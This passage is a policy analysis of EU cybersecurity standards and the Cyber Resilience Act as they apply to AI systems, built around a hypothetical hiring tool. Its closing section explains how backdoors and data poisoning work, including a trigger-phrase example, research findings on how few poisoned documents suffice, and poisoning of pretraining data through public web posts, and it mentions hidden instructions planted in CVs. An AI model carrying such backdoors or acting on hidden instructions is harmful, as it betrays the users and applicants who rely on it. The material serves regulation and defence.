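The 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal, and each has two to nine numbered provisions. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall", which in a standard marks a requirement that anyone claiming to follow the document has to meet. The other 23 contain only "should", which marks a recommendation.

| Phase | Subjects of the principles | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
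|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff awareness, secure design, threats and risks, human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Development | Assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | Communication with users | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | Updates, monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

Maintenance is the only phase with more recommendations than requirements. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs is only recommended, so a company could record an attack, never read the record, and still comply. Using independent security testers is also only recommended.

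Some provisions are very specific. For example, developers must "release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they pass on to others. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The hiring tool's provider could use the hash to check whether anyone had altered the base model on the way. The check would not reveal a backdoor already in the developer's original.

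Other provisions state what a company must do but not how. If customers can query a model through an API, an interface for other software, the developer must have controls against attacks made through it. ETSI gives "placing limits on model access rate" as an example but does not require it. Companies must also "apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs" when designing a model, and again when they revise it in response to user feedback or continuous learning. That would probably cover the hiring tool's monthly retraining, but ETSI does not specify which checks to run.

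The broadest requirement is that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Hardly any system could meet this requirement if it were taken literally. The standard does not define "withstand", so each company can choose its own reading, and will presumably choose a weaker one.

### Who has to do what

prEN 18282 is written for the provider of a high-risk system. EN 304 223 divides the work among "Developers", who create or adapt a model or system, "System Operators", who deploy and maintain it, and "Data Custodians", who control the data. ETSI notes that a Developer can be a provider under the AI Act, while a System Operator can be a deployer, or a provider if it changes the system. One company can have several roles. The hiring tool's provider adapts a model, runs it for customers and keeps the record of recruiters' decisions, so it probably has all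 three.

End-users have one duty, to help protect sensitive data. Job applicants do not fit any of the roles well. The closest is "affected entities", but ETSI defines these as individuals and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems or decisions based on the output". This excludes a candidate whom the tool rejects, since the decision affects them directly. The "not" may be a drafting error, but correcting it would not help applicants much, because the only provision on affected entities recommends that companies support them during and after a security incident.

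Two companion documents add some detail. ETSI TR 104 128 is the implementation guide, with examples and advice for different types of system, including open-source models. ETSI TS 104 216 explains how to evaluate a system against the provisions. Both can help a company understand what "checks and sanitisation" might involve, but neither is necessary for conformance. ETSI has also announced a report on generative AI, TR 104 159, which will cover deepfakes, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright, and will be more prescriptive where necessary.

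### ISO/IEC 27090 and the definitions the draft borrows

ISO and IEC, two global standards organisations, have instead produced a common reference work on threats that contains no duties. They published it on 14 October 2026 as ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*. According to its catalogue entry, it is meant for organisations of any type and size that develop or use AI, and describes the consequences of AI-specific threats and how to detect and mitigate them.

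ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model stealing and prompt injection, according to a web page by the independent consultancy ISO27001security. Each threat gets about a page on how the attack works, its possible consequences and what to do about it. A separate clause covers how mitigations interact, and an annex maps attacks to assets and life cycle stages.

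The consultancy criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and insiders. This matters less for Article 15(5), which is mainly about outside attackers, although it does list model flaws. The consultancy also says the standard deals with threats that worry a system's owner but not those that worry users or third parties. This criticism is more relevant, and it also applies to the note in prEN 18282 about harm to an organisation.

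prEN 18282 alters both of the definitions that it borrows from a draft of this standard, those of data poisoning and model theft, as the iTeh Standards preview shows. In the ISO/IEC draft, a data poisoning attacker manipulated training data "to affect the AI system's behaviour". In prEN 18282, the attacker manipulates the data, "affecting the AI system's behaviour". The original wording describes an aim and the new one a result. Suppose someone adds 300 invented applicants to the hiring tool's records, and a filter deletes them before the next retraining. The original wording clearly covers this attempt. Under the new wording, a provider might argue that no data poisoning took place, although the draft's general definition of "attack" does include attempts.

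Working Group 5 also added a note that equates data poisoning with "data manipulation" in ISO/IEC 19761. The note should be removed, because that standard is about measuring the size of software, and its definition covers any processing of data other than moving it, including calculating an average.

The changes to the definition of model theft are more helpful. The draft mentions copying a model's parameters as well as the model, and a new note classifies model theft as a confidentiality attack. The note links model theft to Article 15(5), which lists confidentiality attacks but not theft. ISO and IEC published the final text five months after prEN 18282 went out for comment, so Working Group 5 will need to check whether the borrowed wording has changed.

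The three documents share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. EN 304 223 cites OWASP's AI Exchange as a reference for ten of its 13 principles, and van der Veer reported that the Exchange also contributed to the other two documents.

### Why a certified company can sell an insecure product

Many companies already hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, and some may hope that it will satisfy the AI Act. That standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security management system* (2022), sets requirements for how a company organises its security. The company has to assess its risks, choose controls, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to how a company develops or uses AI.

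Both add a management system, which a product standard lacks. This is supposed to ensure that someone maintains an AI-specific defence after its designer leaves, since the defence is of little use otherwise. ISO/IEC 27001 also covers conventional threats that prEN 18282 leaves out, such as a stolen administrator password.

But the auditor examines the company's processes, within a scope the company defines. The hiring tool's provider could get its hosting department certified and sell a model that nobody has tested with a doctored CV. It could also sell two hiring tools, one well defended and one not, under the same certificate. Buyers would learn that the company has a procedure for managing risks, but not which risks it accepted in the product they buy.

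JTC 21 had a similar reason to write its own quality management standard. In 2023 it was considering adopting or adapting ISO/IEC 42001, then unfinished, to support the Act. It produced EN 18286 for the provider's quality management system. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith described that text as "home-grown" and explained that quality in it means compliance with the whole AI Act, which is product safety regulation.

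### How far general standards cover AI

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, examined this question before the Act was final. In the agency's report *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) found that general standards, mainly ISO/IEC 27001, its companion catalogue of controls ISO/IEC 27002, and the quality management standard ISO 9001, can reduce part of the risk. They reasoned that AI is essentially software, so measures for software also work for AI if companies get guidance on applying them. For instance, quality standards already deal with manipulated data but do not mention poisoning, so guidance could connect the two.

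They also found several gaps. Companies could not adequately trace data and AI components through their whole life cycle. Standards did not fully reflect the nature of machine learning, especially in metrics and tests. A model is never 100% accurate, so a wrong answer does not in itself reveal an attack. Research on poisoning and adversarial examples was still too immature for complete standards, and no standard adequately covered the competence of the people who audit and test AI. They also pointed out that compliance with ISO/IEC 27001 is "at organisation level, not at system level", and that choosing suitable measures requires analysing the particular system.

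These findings date from March 2023, when the proposed Article 15 did not yet mention model poisoning or confidentiality attacks. ISO/IEC 27090 now provides much of the guidance the authors wanted, and EN 304 223 addresses part of the tracing problem through its provisions on hashes and training data records. The gap in metrics and tests remains, because EN 304 223 requires developers to test a system before release but sets no measure or minimum result, and ISO/IEC 27090 is only guidance. If prEN 18282 provides real acceptance criteria, it will add something that neither document has.

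### The three documents compared

| | prEN 18282 | EN 304 223 | ISO/IEC 27090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI-specific cybersecurity | AI security, with some conventional measures such as access control and patching | AI-specific threats and how to detect and mitigate them |
| Systems covered | High-risk AI systems, others if the provider wishes | All AI systems meant for deployment | AI systems of any organisation that develops or uses them |
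| Kind of requirement | Risk assessment, then measures that the provider selects and justifies | 49 provisions with requirements and 23 with only recommendations | Guidance only |
| Legal effect under the AI Act | None yet; presumption of conformity once the Commission cites it | None | None |
| Free access | Preview only; full draft from €149.80 | Yes | No; DIN sold the final draft from €233.60 |

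EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but an authority need not presume that a provider who follows it complies with the Act. The standard's entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no directive or regulation that it supports. A provider may still use it as evidence that its defences are appropriate.

### Fixed duties or choice by risk

EN 304 223 and prEN 18282 are more alike than the words "baseline" and "risk-based" suggest. Both require companies to analyse threats and manage risks, and EN 304 223 lets System Operators consider cost when they choose controls. Operators must justify using a poorly documented model, much as providers under prEN 18282 must justify alternative measures. The two approaches differ in whether a company may drop a measure because its own risk assessment finds little need for it. Under EN 304 223, companies must keep an inventory of assets, log activity, have an incident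 plan and re-run evaluations on a released model before using it, whatever their risk assessments find.

Supporters of fixed duties can argue that companies with the least security expertise are also the most likely to underestimate their risks, so a choice of measures helps them least. Under fixed duties, the provider in the previous section that accepted every risk and changed almost nothing would at least have to evaluate its base model and log what the tool did. A customer or inspector could also check in an afternoon whether an incident plan exists, without arguing about the probability of an attack.

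The argument for choosing measures by risk is that a single list can hardly suit both the hiring tool and the garden centre. As a System Operator, the garden centre would have to keep all its staff up to date on the latest AI threats, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and adapt its disaster recovery plan to attacks on AI, which is a lot of work for a chatbot that only answers questions about pruning roses. The same list is too weak for the hiring tool because it sets no minimum test result for doctored CVs, and adding one would make the list stricter for the garden centre too. In its analysis for the Paris AI summit, ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, recommended that anyone deploying an AI system carry out a dedicated risk analysis to choose suitable measures. Bezombes and colleagues likewise wanted security requirements to follow from an analysis of each system. Cadzow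 was one of those colleagues, and his committee later wrote the baseline, so a common baseline is evidently compatible with choosing measures by risk.

The argument for choosing measures by risk is stronger for defences of the model itself, because their effect varies so much from one high-risk system to another. It is weak for hashes, records of where data came from, and logs, which need few resources, work in much the same way almost everywhere and do not depend on immature research. Working Group 5 could make a few such measures compulsory in clause 10 wherever they apply, if it has not already done so, and leave the rest to be chosen by risk.

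prEN 18282 should not copy ETSI's rule that operators choose controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance", because a company may be willing to tolerate a rigged ranking.

### One provision under both standards

Suppose the hiring tool's provider also trains its model on 50,000 career profiles copied from public websites. Provision 5.2.4-2 of EN 304 223 warns that somebody might have poisoned public data and that developers will probably discover this only after training, "if at all". Developers must therefore document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how the model uses it. Another provision recommends recording at least the source, such as the address of each page, and the date and time of collection.

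In June, a researcher reports that someone doctored profiles on one of these websites between 3 and 10 March. The provider searches its records and finds 400 profiles from that site, 120 of them collected between those dates. It deletes the 120 and retrains the model. If it had followed only the "shall" requirement and recorded the source as "public career sites, spring", it would not know which profiles to delete.

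The provision does not cover the recruiters' decisions, which are not public. It also does not help the provider find out what data the base model was trained on, unless the base model's developer kept records of that data and shared them.

Under prEN 18282, this record would be only a small part of the work. Judging by the headings, the provider would also have to assess the risk from poisoned profiles and consider all five kinds of measure against it. Other parts of EN 304 223 would already cover some of this work, since they require data checks, threat analysis and an incident plan.

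The larger difference is in testing. prEN 18282 has a subclause on poisoning resistance testing and another on acceptance criteria. In such a test, the provider might plant 100 fake profiles with the same obscure certificate in a copy of its training data, train a model on it and measure how many places the certificate raises a candidate in the ranking. If it raised the candidate 40 places, a strict acceptance criterion would keep the tool off the market. Under EN 304 223, running the test would be enough to meet the testing requirement, and whether a tool with that result "withstands" adversarial attacks would remain a matter of opinion.

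## The case for relying on the Cyber Resilience Act

prEN 18282 leaves attacks that do not target the model, such as the theft of an administrator's password, to other rules. For most connected products sold in the EU, the main ones are in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), usually called the CRA. One could argue that this general law should do most of the work for AI products too, with a few additions for attacks on models.

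EU legislators partly accepted that argument. Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but the conditions are stricter than they first appear.

### What the CRA requires of a product

The CRA applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software with a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. Routers, phone apps and connected toys are examples. The "manufacturer" is whoever markets the product under its own name, so the manufacturer of an AI product will usually also be its provider under the AI Act.

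Annex I contains the essential requirements. Part I deals with the product's properties. It starts with a general duty to ensure a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks, then adds 13 specific requirements, which apply where the manufacturer's risk assessment finds them relevant. They include:

- no known exploitable vulnerabilities when the product goes on sale
- secure default settings
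- security updates, automatic where applicable
- protection against unauthorised access
- confidentiality and integrity of data
- availability of essential functions, even after an incident
- records of relevant internal activity.

Part II covers how manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities. The manufacturer must keep a software bill of materials (a machine-readable list of the product's components), test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay, publish information about the ones it has fixed, and give outsiders a way to report new ones. These duties last at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. A manufacturer that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

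Under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a manufacturer that considers a requirement inapplicable must justify this in its technical documentation. prEN 18282 also relies on risk assessment and written justification, and the iTeh Standards preview shows that the draft adapts its definition of cybersecurity risk from the CRA. A company could therefore assess ordinary and AI-specific risks on the same scale.

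### Reporting duties and dates

Manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event since 11 September 2026. They report through a single platform to ENISA and a national computer security incident response team, and must also inform affected users.

| | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
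| Final report | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | One month after the fuller notification |

These deadlines suit ordinary software better than AI models. Suppose an employer proves that an applicant reached the top of an AI tool's ranking by hiding an instruction in a CV. If the CRA applies to the tool, the provider probably has to send a warning within 24 hours, because somebody has exploited a weakness in the product. This is uncertain because the CRA counts only exploitation "without permission of the system owner", and the applicant had permission to upload a CV. The words "unauthorised third parties" in Article 15(5) of the AI Act raise the same problem. The Commission could settle it for both laws with one worked example.

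The remaining duties for manufacturers apply from 11 December 2027. That is nine days after the high-risk rules start to apply to the hiring tool, and almost eight months before they apply to AI in products such as lifts. Products already on the market by then need to meet the essential requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them, but the reporting duties apply to them either way.

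### Why one general law might be enough

An AI product consists largely of ordinary software, and an attacker will usually choose the easiest way in. If the hiring tool's provider has €50,000 to spend on security and its administrators log in without a second factor, adding one probably protects applicants better than an experimental defence against doctored CVs. A general law encourages the company to compare the two risks, while a standard that covers only AI-specific risks could draw its attention to the less urgent one.

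The CRA also covers products that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, such as a baby monitor with an AI camera. It requires manufacturers to check the components they buy or download, including free open-source software, and to report any vulnerabilities they find to the components' maintainers. Manufacturers of high-risk AI systems can use one risk assessment, one technical file and one declaration of conformity for both laws.

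The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, also relies on implementing existing cybersecurity laws, including the CRA. However, it offers only limited support for the argument because it is mainly about AI as a tool for attackers and defenders, not as a target of attacks.

### Article 12 and its third condition

Authorities must treat a high-risk AI system within the CRA's scope as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if three conditions are met:

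1. The product meets the essential requirements in Part I of Annex I.
2. The manufacturer's processes meet those in Part II.
3. The EU declaration of conformity issued under the CRA demonstrates that the system achieves the level of cybersecurity protection required by Article 15.

Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness are unaffected.

The third condition greatly reduces the value of the shortcut, because a provider that meets the CRA's general requirements must still show that it has reached the level of protection the AI Act requires. The provider mainly gains a single procedure and a single set of documents.

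It is less clear how a declaration of conformity can "demonstrate" anything, since it is a short form with the product's name, the manufacturer's address, a signature and a list of the standards used. On a lenient reading, the manufacturer just adds a sentence claiming that the system meets Article 15. On a stricter reading, the technical file must contain evidence for that claim, and the declaration refers to the standards behind it. The stricter reading is more convincing, because the lenient one would make the third condition almost meaningless. Under the stricter reading, a manufacturer could list prEN 18282 in the declaration as the basis for the AI-specific part of the claim.

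Recital 51 of the CRA supports the stricter reading. Under it, the CRA risk assessment of a high-risk AI system should consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's use, behaviour or performance, including through "data poisoning or adversarial attacks". The recital also mentions risks to fundamental rights, where relevant. That mention helps rejected job applicants, who are not the tool's users and whom an ordinary product-security assessment might overlook.

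Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create duties by themselves. This recital names only two kinds of attack, as examples, and does not explain how to assess them. An inspector could use it to criticise a risk assessment that omits poisoning, but not to decide whether a filter that catches 80% of poisoned records is good enough.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change these conditions. Its recital 19 says that the rule in Article 12 should also appear in the AI Act to make it more visible, and that the relationship between the two laws should stay the same. The new provision has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. It will have little effect before December 2027, when the requirements it connects start to apply.

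### Who assesses the product

For products covered by Article 12, the AI Act's assessment procedure normally replaces the CRA's. A provider that may assess its own system under the AI Act may also assess whether the system meets the CRA requirements. If the AI Act requires an outside assessor, known as a notified body, the same body can check both sets of requirements, provided the authorities have confirmed that it meets the CRA's conditions for such bodies.

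The CRA makes an exception for "important" and "critical" products, so that the AI Act's procedure does not lower the level of scrutiny:

| CRA category | Examples | How manufacturers show that they meet the CRA |
|---|---|---|
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, network management systems | Self-assessment only if they fully apply harmonised standards or an accepted substitute; otherwise a notified body |
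| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant microprocessors | A notified body or an EU cybersecurity certificate |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | An EU certificate if the Commission requires one; otherwise as for class II |

Suppose a network management system uses AI as a safety component in running an electricity grid. The AI Act lets the provider assess this system itself. Under the CRA, the system is an important product of class I, so if the provider has applied the relevant harmonised standard only in part, a notified body must check that the system meets the CRA requirements. The provider can still do the rest of the AI Act assessment itself.

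The hiring tool does not belong to any of these categories. Adding a password manager would not change that, because a product does not count as important just because one of its components does.

### Certification under Article 42(2) of the AI Act

A provider can also use a cybersecurity certificate. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, authorities presume that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate or statement of conformity under an EU cybersecurity scheme with references published in the Official Journal. This route does not depend on the CRA, so it is also open to products outside the CRA's scope.

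The presumption covers only what the certificate covers. The CRA mentions one existing scheme, the EUCC, which builds on the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of IT products. An evaluator following that method checks the security claims the developer has made for the product. If the claims for a hiring tool covered logins and encryption but not doctored CVs, the certificate would give no presumption about doctored CVs. To cover all of Article 15(5), a scheme would need criteria for poisoning, evasion and model theft, so writing one would raise the same problem that prEN 18282 has to solve.

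### Do the CRA's standards cover attacks on AI?

The CRA relies on harmonised standards in the same way the AI Act does. The first two, EN 40000-1-1 and EN 40000-1-2, came out on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* explains that they set out generic principles for managing a product's security from design to decommissioning. More than 30 CRA standards are in preparation, and those for particular types of product will contain the detailed requirements. The announcement does not mention attacks on AI models or any citation in the Official Journal.

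ETSI released final drafts of 17 product standards on 13 August. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) lists the product categories, which range from operating systems and routers to internet-connected toys but do not include AI. According to Poireault, several drafts require modern cryptography, secure default settings, a software bill of materials and updates after sale. Comment periods ended between mid-September and mid-November, and ETSI expected to have final versions by December 2026.

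One of the 17 might still include a clause on manipulated inputs. The one on smart home products is the most likely to, since the CRA's list of important products includes general-purpose virtual assistants for the home. Such a clause would hardly help the hiring tool's provider, whose product does not fit any of the 17 categories.

The general requirements would also be difficult to interpret as covering attacks on models. Part I requires products to protect data against manipulation "not authorised by the user". Suppose the hiring tool encrypts each CV on its way to the server and checks that nobody has altered it. A CV with a hidden instruction passes this check, because it arrives exactly as the applicant wrote it. A rival could also copy the model by submitting thousands of invented CVs, without breaking the encryption.

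The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities, by contrast, may be too strict. Taken literally, it would keep a hiring tool off the market if its provider knew that some hidden instructions still worked. The CRA allows for cases where a requirement is incompatible with the nature of a product, and recital 55 suggests dealing with the remaining risk by other means, such as limiting the product to trusted environments or warning users. But a hiring tool cannot be limited to trusted applicants, and a warning in the manual is the same weak measure that a careless provider might choose under prEN 18282.

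Security updates raise a further difficulty because manufacturers must, where technically feasible, deliver them separately from changes to a product's functions. They can often do this when fixing a faulty login page. But if the provider retrains its model to remove a backdoor, the new model may also rank thousands of honest applicants differently, and the security fix would then change the product's main function.

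The software bill of materials is not much help with poisoning either. It must cover at least the top-level software components, so it might list a downloaded base model, but the CRA does not require it to list the model's training data.

### What prEN 18282 leaves to other rules

The draft has the opposite gap, since its introduction leaves infrastructure and ordinary software to "applicable ICT cybersecurity standards and established cybersecurity practices". By its own description, it is one of several harmonised standards for the AI Act that providers should use together. But prEN 18282 is the one for cybersecurity, and no other planned AI Act standard is meant to cover stolen passwords.

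The draft's contents list includes Annex ZA, which is about three pages long and mentions only the AI Act in its title. There is no corresponding annex for the CRA, so following prEN 18282 would not create a presumption of conformity with the CRA. Annex C, a one-page list of related standards, is only informative. It may point providers to suitable general standards, but it cannot extend the presumption to them.

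For a product within the CRA's scope, the manufacturer could use the CRA standards for ordinary security and prEN 18282 for attacks on the model, and list both in one declaration. The following table is an unofficial comparison of the CRA's text with the draft's headings. An empty match means only that no heading deals with the subject.

| CRA requirement | Closest part of prEN 18282 | Main difference |
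|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 13) | Clauses 6 to 9 | The draft covers only AI-specific risks |
| Appropriate level of security (Annex I, Part I, point 1) | 5.3, required outcomes; 11.9, acceptance criteria | The CRA sets no test for models |
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities | Clause 7; 10.5, model flaws | Some model weaknesses have no complete fix |
| Secure default settings | None | Left to conventional security |
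| Security updates | "Resolve" subclauses in clause 10 | Repairing a model may mean retraining it |
| Protection against unauthorised access | None | Left to conventional security |
| Confidentiality of data | 10.4 and 11.6, confidentiality attacks and testing | The draft includes theft through ordinary queries |
| Integrity of data and programs | 10.1, 10.2 and 11.4, poisoning | Poisoned data can arrive through permitted channels |
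| No specific requirement on deceptive inputs | 10.3 and 11.5, evasion and adversarial testing | Under the CRA, only the general duty and recital 51 apply |
| Availability of essential functions | None | Left to conventional security |
| Limiting the impact of incidents | "Control" subclauses in clause 10 | Similar aims |
| Recording and monitoring activity | "Detect" subclauses in clause 10 | The draft looks for signs of attacks on models |
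| List of software components | 6.3 and Annex D, assets | The draft's assets probably include training data |
| Regular security tests | Clause 11 | The draft has separate tests for each type of attack |
| Disclosure of vulnerabilities and reporting to authorities | None | The CRA sets deadlines |
| Technical documentation | Clause 12 | One file can serve both laws |

Neither the CRA nor the draft standard could replace the other. The CRA is stronger on access, updates and reporting, while the draft has headings for attacks that the CRA mentions only in a recital. How well the two fit together depends heavily on the product.

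### A connected lift and a robot arm

A lift manufacturer installs an AI camera that keeps the doors open while someone stands between them. The lift connects to the internet for remote maintenance. The camera is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. An AI program that only shortens waiting times would not be a safety component, because recital 7 of the Omnibus excludes systems that solely optimise performance.

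Here both laws apply and Article 12 works as intended. The CRA's access requirements are directly relevant if an intruder uses a stolen maintenance password to switch off the camera, but not if someone sticks a printed pattern on the wall that makes the model detect an empty doorway. For the second attack, the manufacturer would need evidence from adversarial testing, and prEN 18282 is the natural source of a method. The manufacturer can then combine the results in one file and follow the assessment procedure in lift law.

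The answer would be different for a robot arm that uses a similar camera to stop when a worker comes too close. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as the larger of its two changes to other product laws. Eurogip, a French organisation that studies workplace risks, explains that the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply to machinery, so a manufacturer should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

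General product law therefore does impose most of the requirements on the robot arm. The manufacturer has to comply with the CRA and the Machinery Regulation, which has its own requirements on protection against corruption and on the safety and reliability of control systems. Article 12 has little effect here, because Article 15 does not apply directly. Laws in Section B are to include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". Until then, the manufacturer could voluntarily use prEN 18282 to test the camera. It would have less legal reason to do so than the lift manufacturer, although a failure could injure someone in either case.

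### An AI medical device

Software that marks suspected tumours on hospital scans is outside the CRA's scope, because the CRA excludes products covered by the EU's two medical device regulations. The AI Act still applies, but the provider cannot use Article 12 of the CRA, which is limited to products within the CRA's scope.

The provider could use prEN 18282 for AI-specific attacks, such as an altered scan that hides a tumour. For ordinary security, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to set minimum IT security measures, including protection against unauthorised access. A manufacturer can use much of the same evidence under the AI Act, but no counterpart to Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires authorities to accept it as proof of compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act.

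Recital 5 of the Omnibus provides for the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where other product law gives equivalent protection. The Commission could use this power to limit the ordinary security requirements and leave the AI-specific ones in place.

A small change in a product's purpose can determine whether the CRA applies to it. A wristband that tracks a wearer's pulse for fitness is an important product under the CRA. If the manufacturer sells it as a medical device, the CRA no longer applies, even if the hardware, the model and the possible attacks are the same.

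### A hosted recruitment service

Suppose the hiring tool runs entirely on the provider's servers and recruiters use it through a web browser. The CRA covers remote data processing only where a product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer develops it or is responsible for its development. The tool probably does not qualify, because no separate product depends on it. If the provider also sells a phone app that fetches rankings from the same servers, the part of the service that supplies the app falls within the CRA.

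The app therefore changes which law applies, even though an intruder with the administrator's password could do the same damage without the app. *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (European Commission, July 2026) announced guidance that includes 67 practical examples and covers remote data processing. The guidance may help companies with borderline cases, but it is not binding and cannot bring purely hosted services into the CRA.

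For cloud services, Recital 12 of the CRA refers to the NIS2 Directive. That directive sets security duties for organisations, not individual products, and it generally covers cloud service providers only if they are medium-sized or larger. A hiring tool provider with eight employees would probably be too small. Even a larger provider would not gain a presumption of conformity with the AI Act by complying with NIS2.

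The first sentence of Article 15(5) still requires the hosted tool to be resilient against the stolen password. The provider could cite an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, EN 304 223 or the new EN 40000 standards as evidence, but an authority could find any of them insufficient. Unless the provider obtains a certificate that covers this risk under Article 42(2), it has to make its own argument that it complies, even though this is the part of security where established methods are most mature.

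This is the weakest point in the case for relying on the CRA, since many companies sell software as a hosted service. Legislators could fix it by letting providers of hosted high-risk systems opt in to the CRA's requirements and use its Article 12. Alternatively, the Commission could request a short AI Act standard on conventional security that reuses the CRA's technical requirements. Either solution would help the hiring tool's provider more than adding general password advice to prEN 18282.

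## Can poisoned data and models be kept out or found?

The CRA mentions data poisoning only in a recital, so providers who want detailed requirements have to look to prEN 18282. Clause 10.1 of the draft covers data poisoning, clause 10.2 model poisoning, and clause 11.4 "poisoning resistance testing". Going by the page numbers in the iTeh Standards sample, clauses 10.1 and 10.2 together take up four to five pages and clause 11.4 less than one. The text of these clauses is in the paid part, but the definitions show which attacks they need to address.

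The draft counts fine-tuning data as training data, so fake entries in the hiring tool's record of recruiters' decisions are data poisoning. Doctored documents that the tool retrieves while running also count as data poisoning. A note to the definition of model poisoning lists its effects as "hidden behaviour, backdoors, or degraded performance".

One common case could fall under either clause. Suppose an attacker plants pages on the web, the developer of the base model unknowingly trains on them, and the hiring tool's provider downloads the trained model. The attacker poisoned the developer's data, but the provider receives only the compromised model and cannot check the data behind it. Working Group 5 should therefore make clear that clause 10.2 applies.

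### How a backdoor works

A backdoor stays inactive until a certain trigger appears in the model's input. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a simple example with a small language model:

1. The training examples teach the model to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer.
2. The attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some examples and changes their answers to agree with the user's mistake.
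3. The model learns both patterns during training.
4. Afterwards, it still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, but it repeats the user's mistake almost every time the phrase appears.

Testing this model with ordinary questions will reveal nothing unusual. Guessing the trigger phrase is impractical because it consists of four word pieces from a vocabulary of 49,152, which allows almost six quintillion sequences. A trigger can also be a topic or a writing style, in which case there is no fixed phrase to guess.

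### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, so larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text and the same share means more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models more text and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. In these documents, a trigger was followed by gibberish.

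With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The hiring tool's provider therefore can't rely on honest recruiters' decisions to stop a batch of invented ones from affecting the model. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) even reports, from experiments with small open-weight models, that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen its effect.

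However, the figure of 250 comes from testing a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, with models of up to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

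In the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests when the trigger was ordinary text in the request, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string planted in material the agent read. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on general capability tests.

A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant roughly 500,000 documents in this experiment. With 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests. Planting a harmful action that survives post-training therefore probably takes far more than 250 documents. However, the ordinary trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest, and commercial models are much larger still.

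An attacker can plant this text without controlling a website. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can feasibly get text into pretraining data through the parts of web pages where the public can post.

### Checking the data by hand or with filters

Suppose the base model's developer has 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and reads 10,000 chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one poisoned document is about 1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)^10,000, or 22%. For a 95% chance, the developer would have to read about 120,000 documents, which at a minute each is about a year's work for one person.

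This assumes that the reader always recognises a poisoned document. If the reader recognises only half of them, they would have to read about 240,000 documents to be 95% certain of finding one. Finding one leaves the other 249 in place, but gives the developer a pattern to search for.

By the same calculation, if 250 of the hiring tool's own 50,000 career profiles are fake, a random check of about 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A single employee could check that many in two days. Clause 10.1 could reasonably require such checks for data that a provider collects itself, but they are of little use for text from the whole web.

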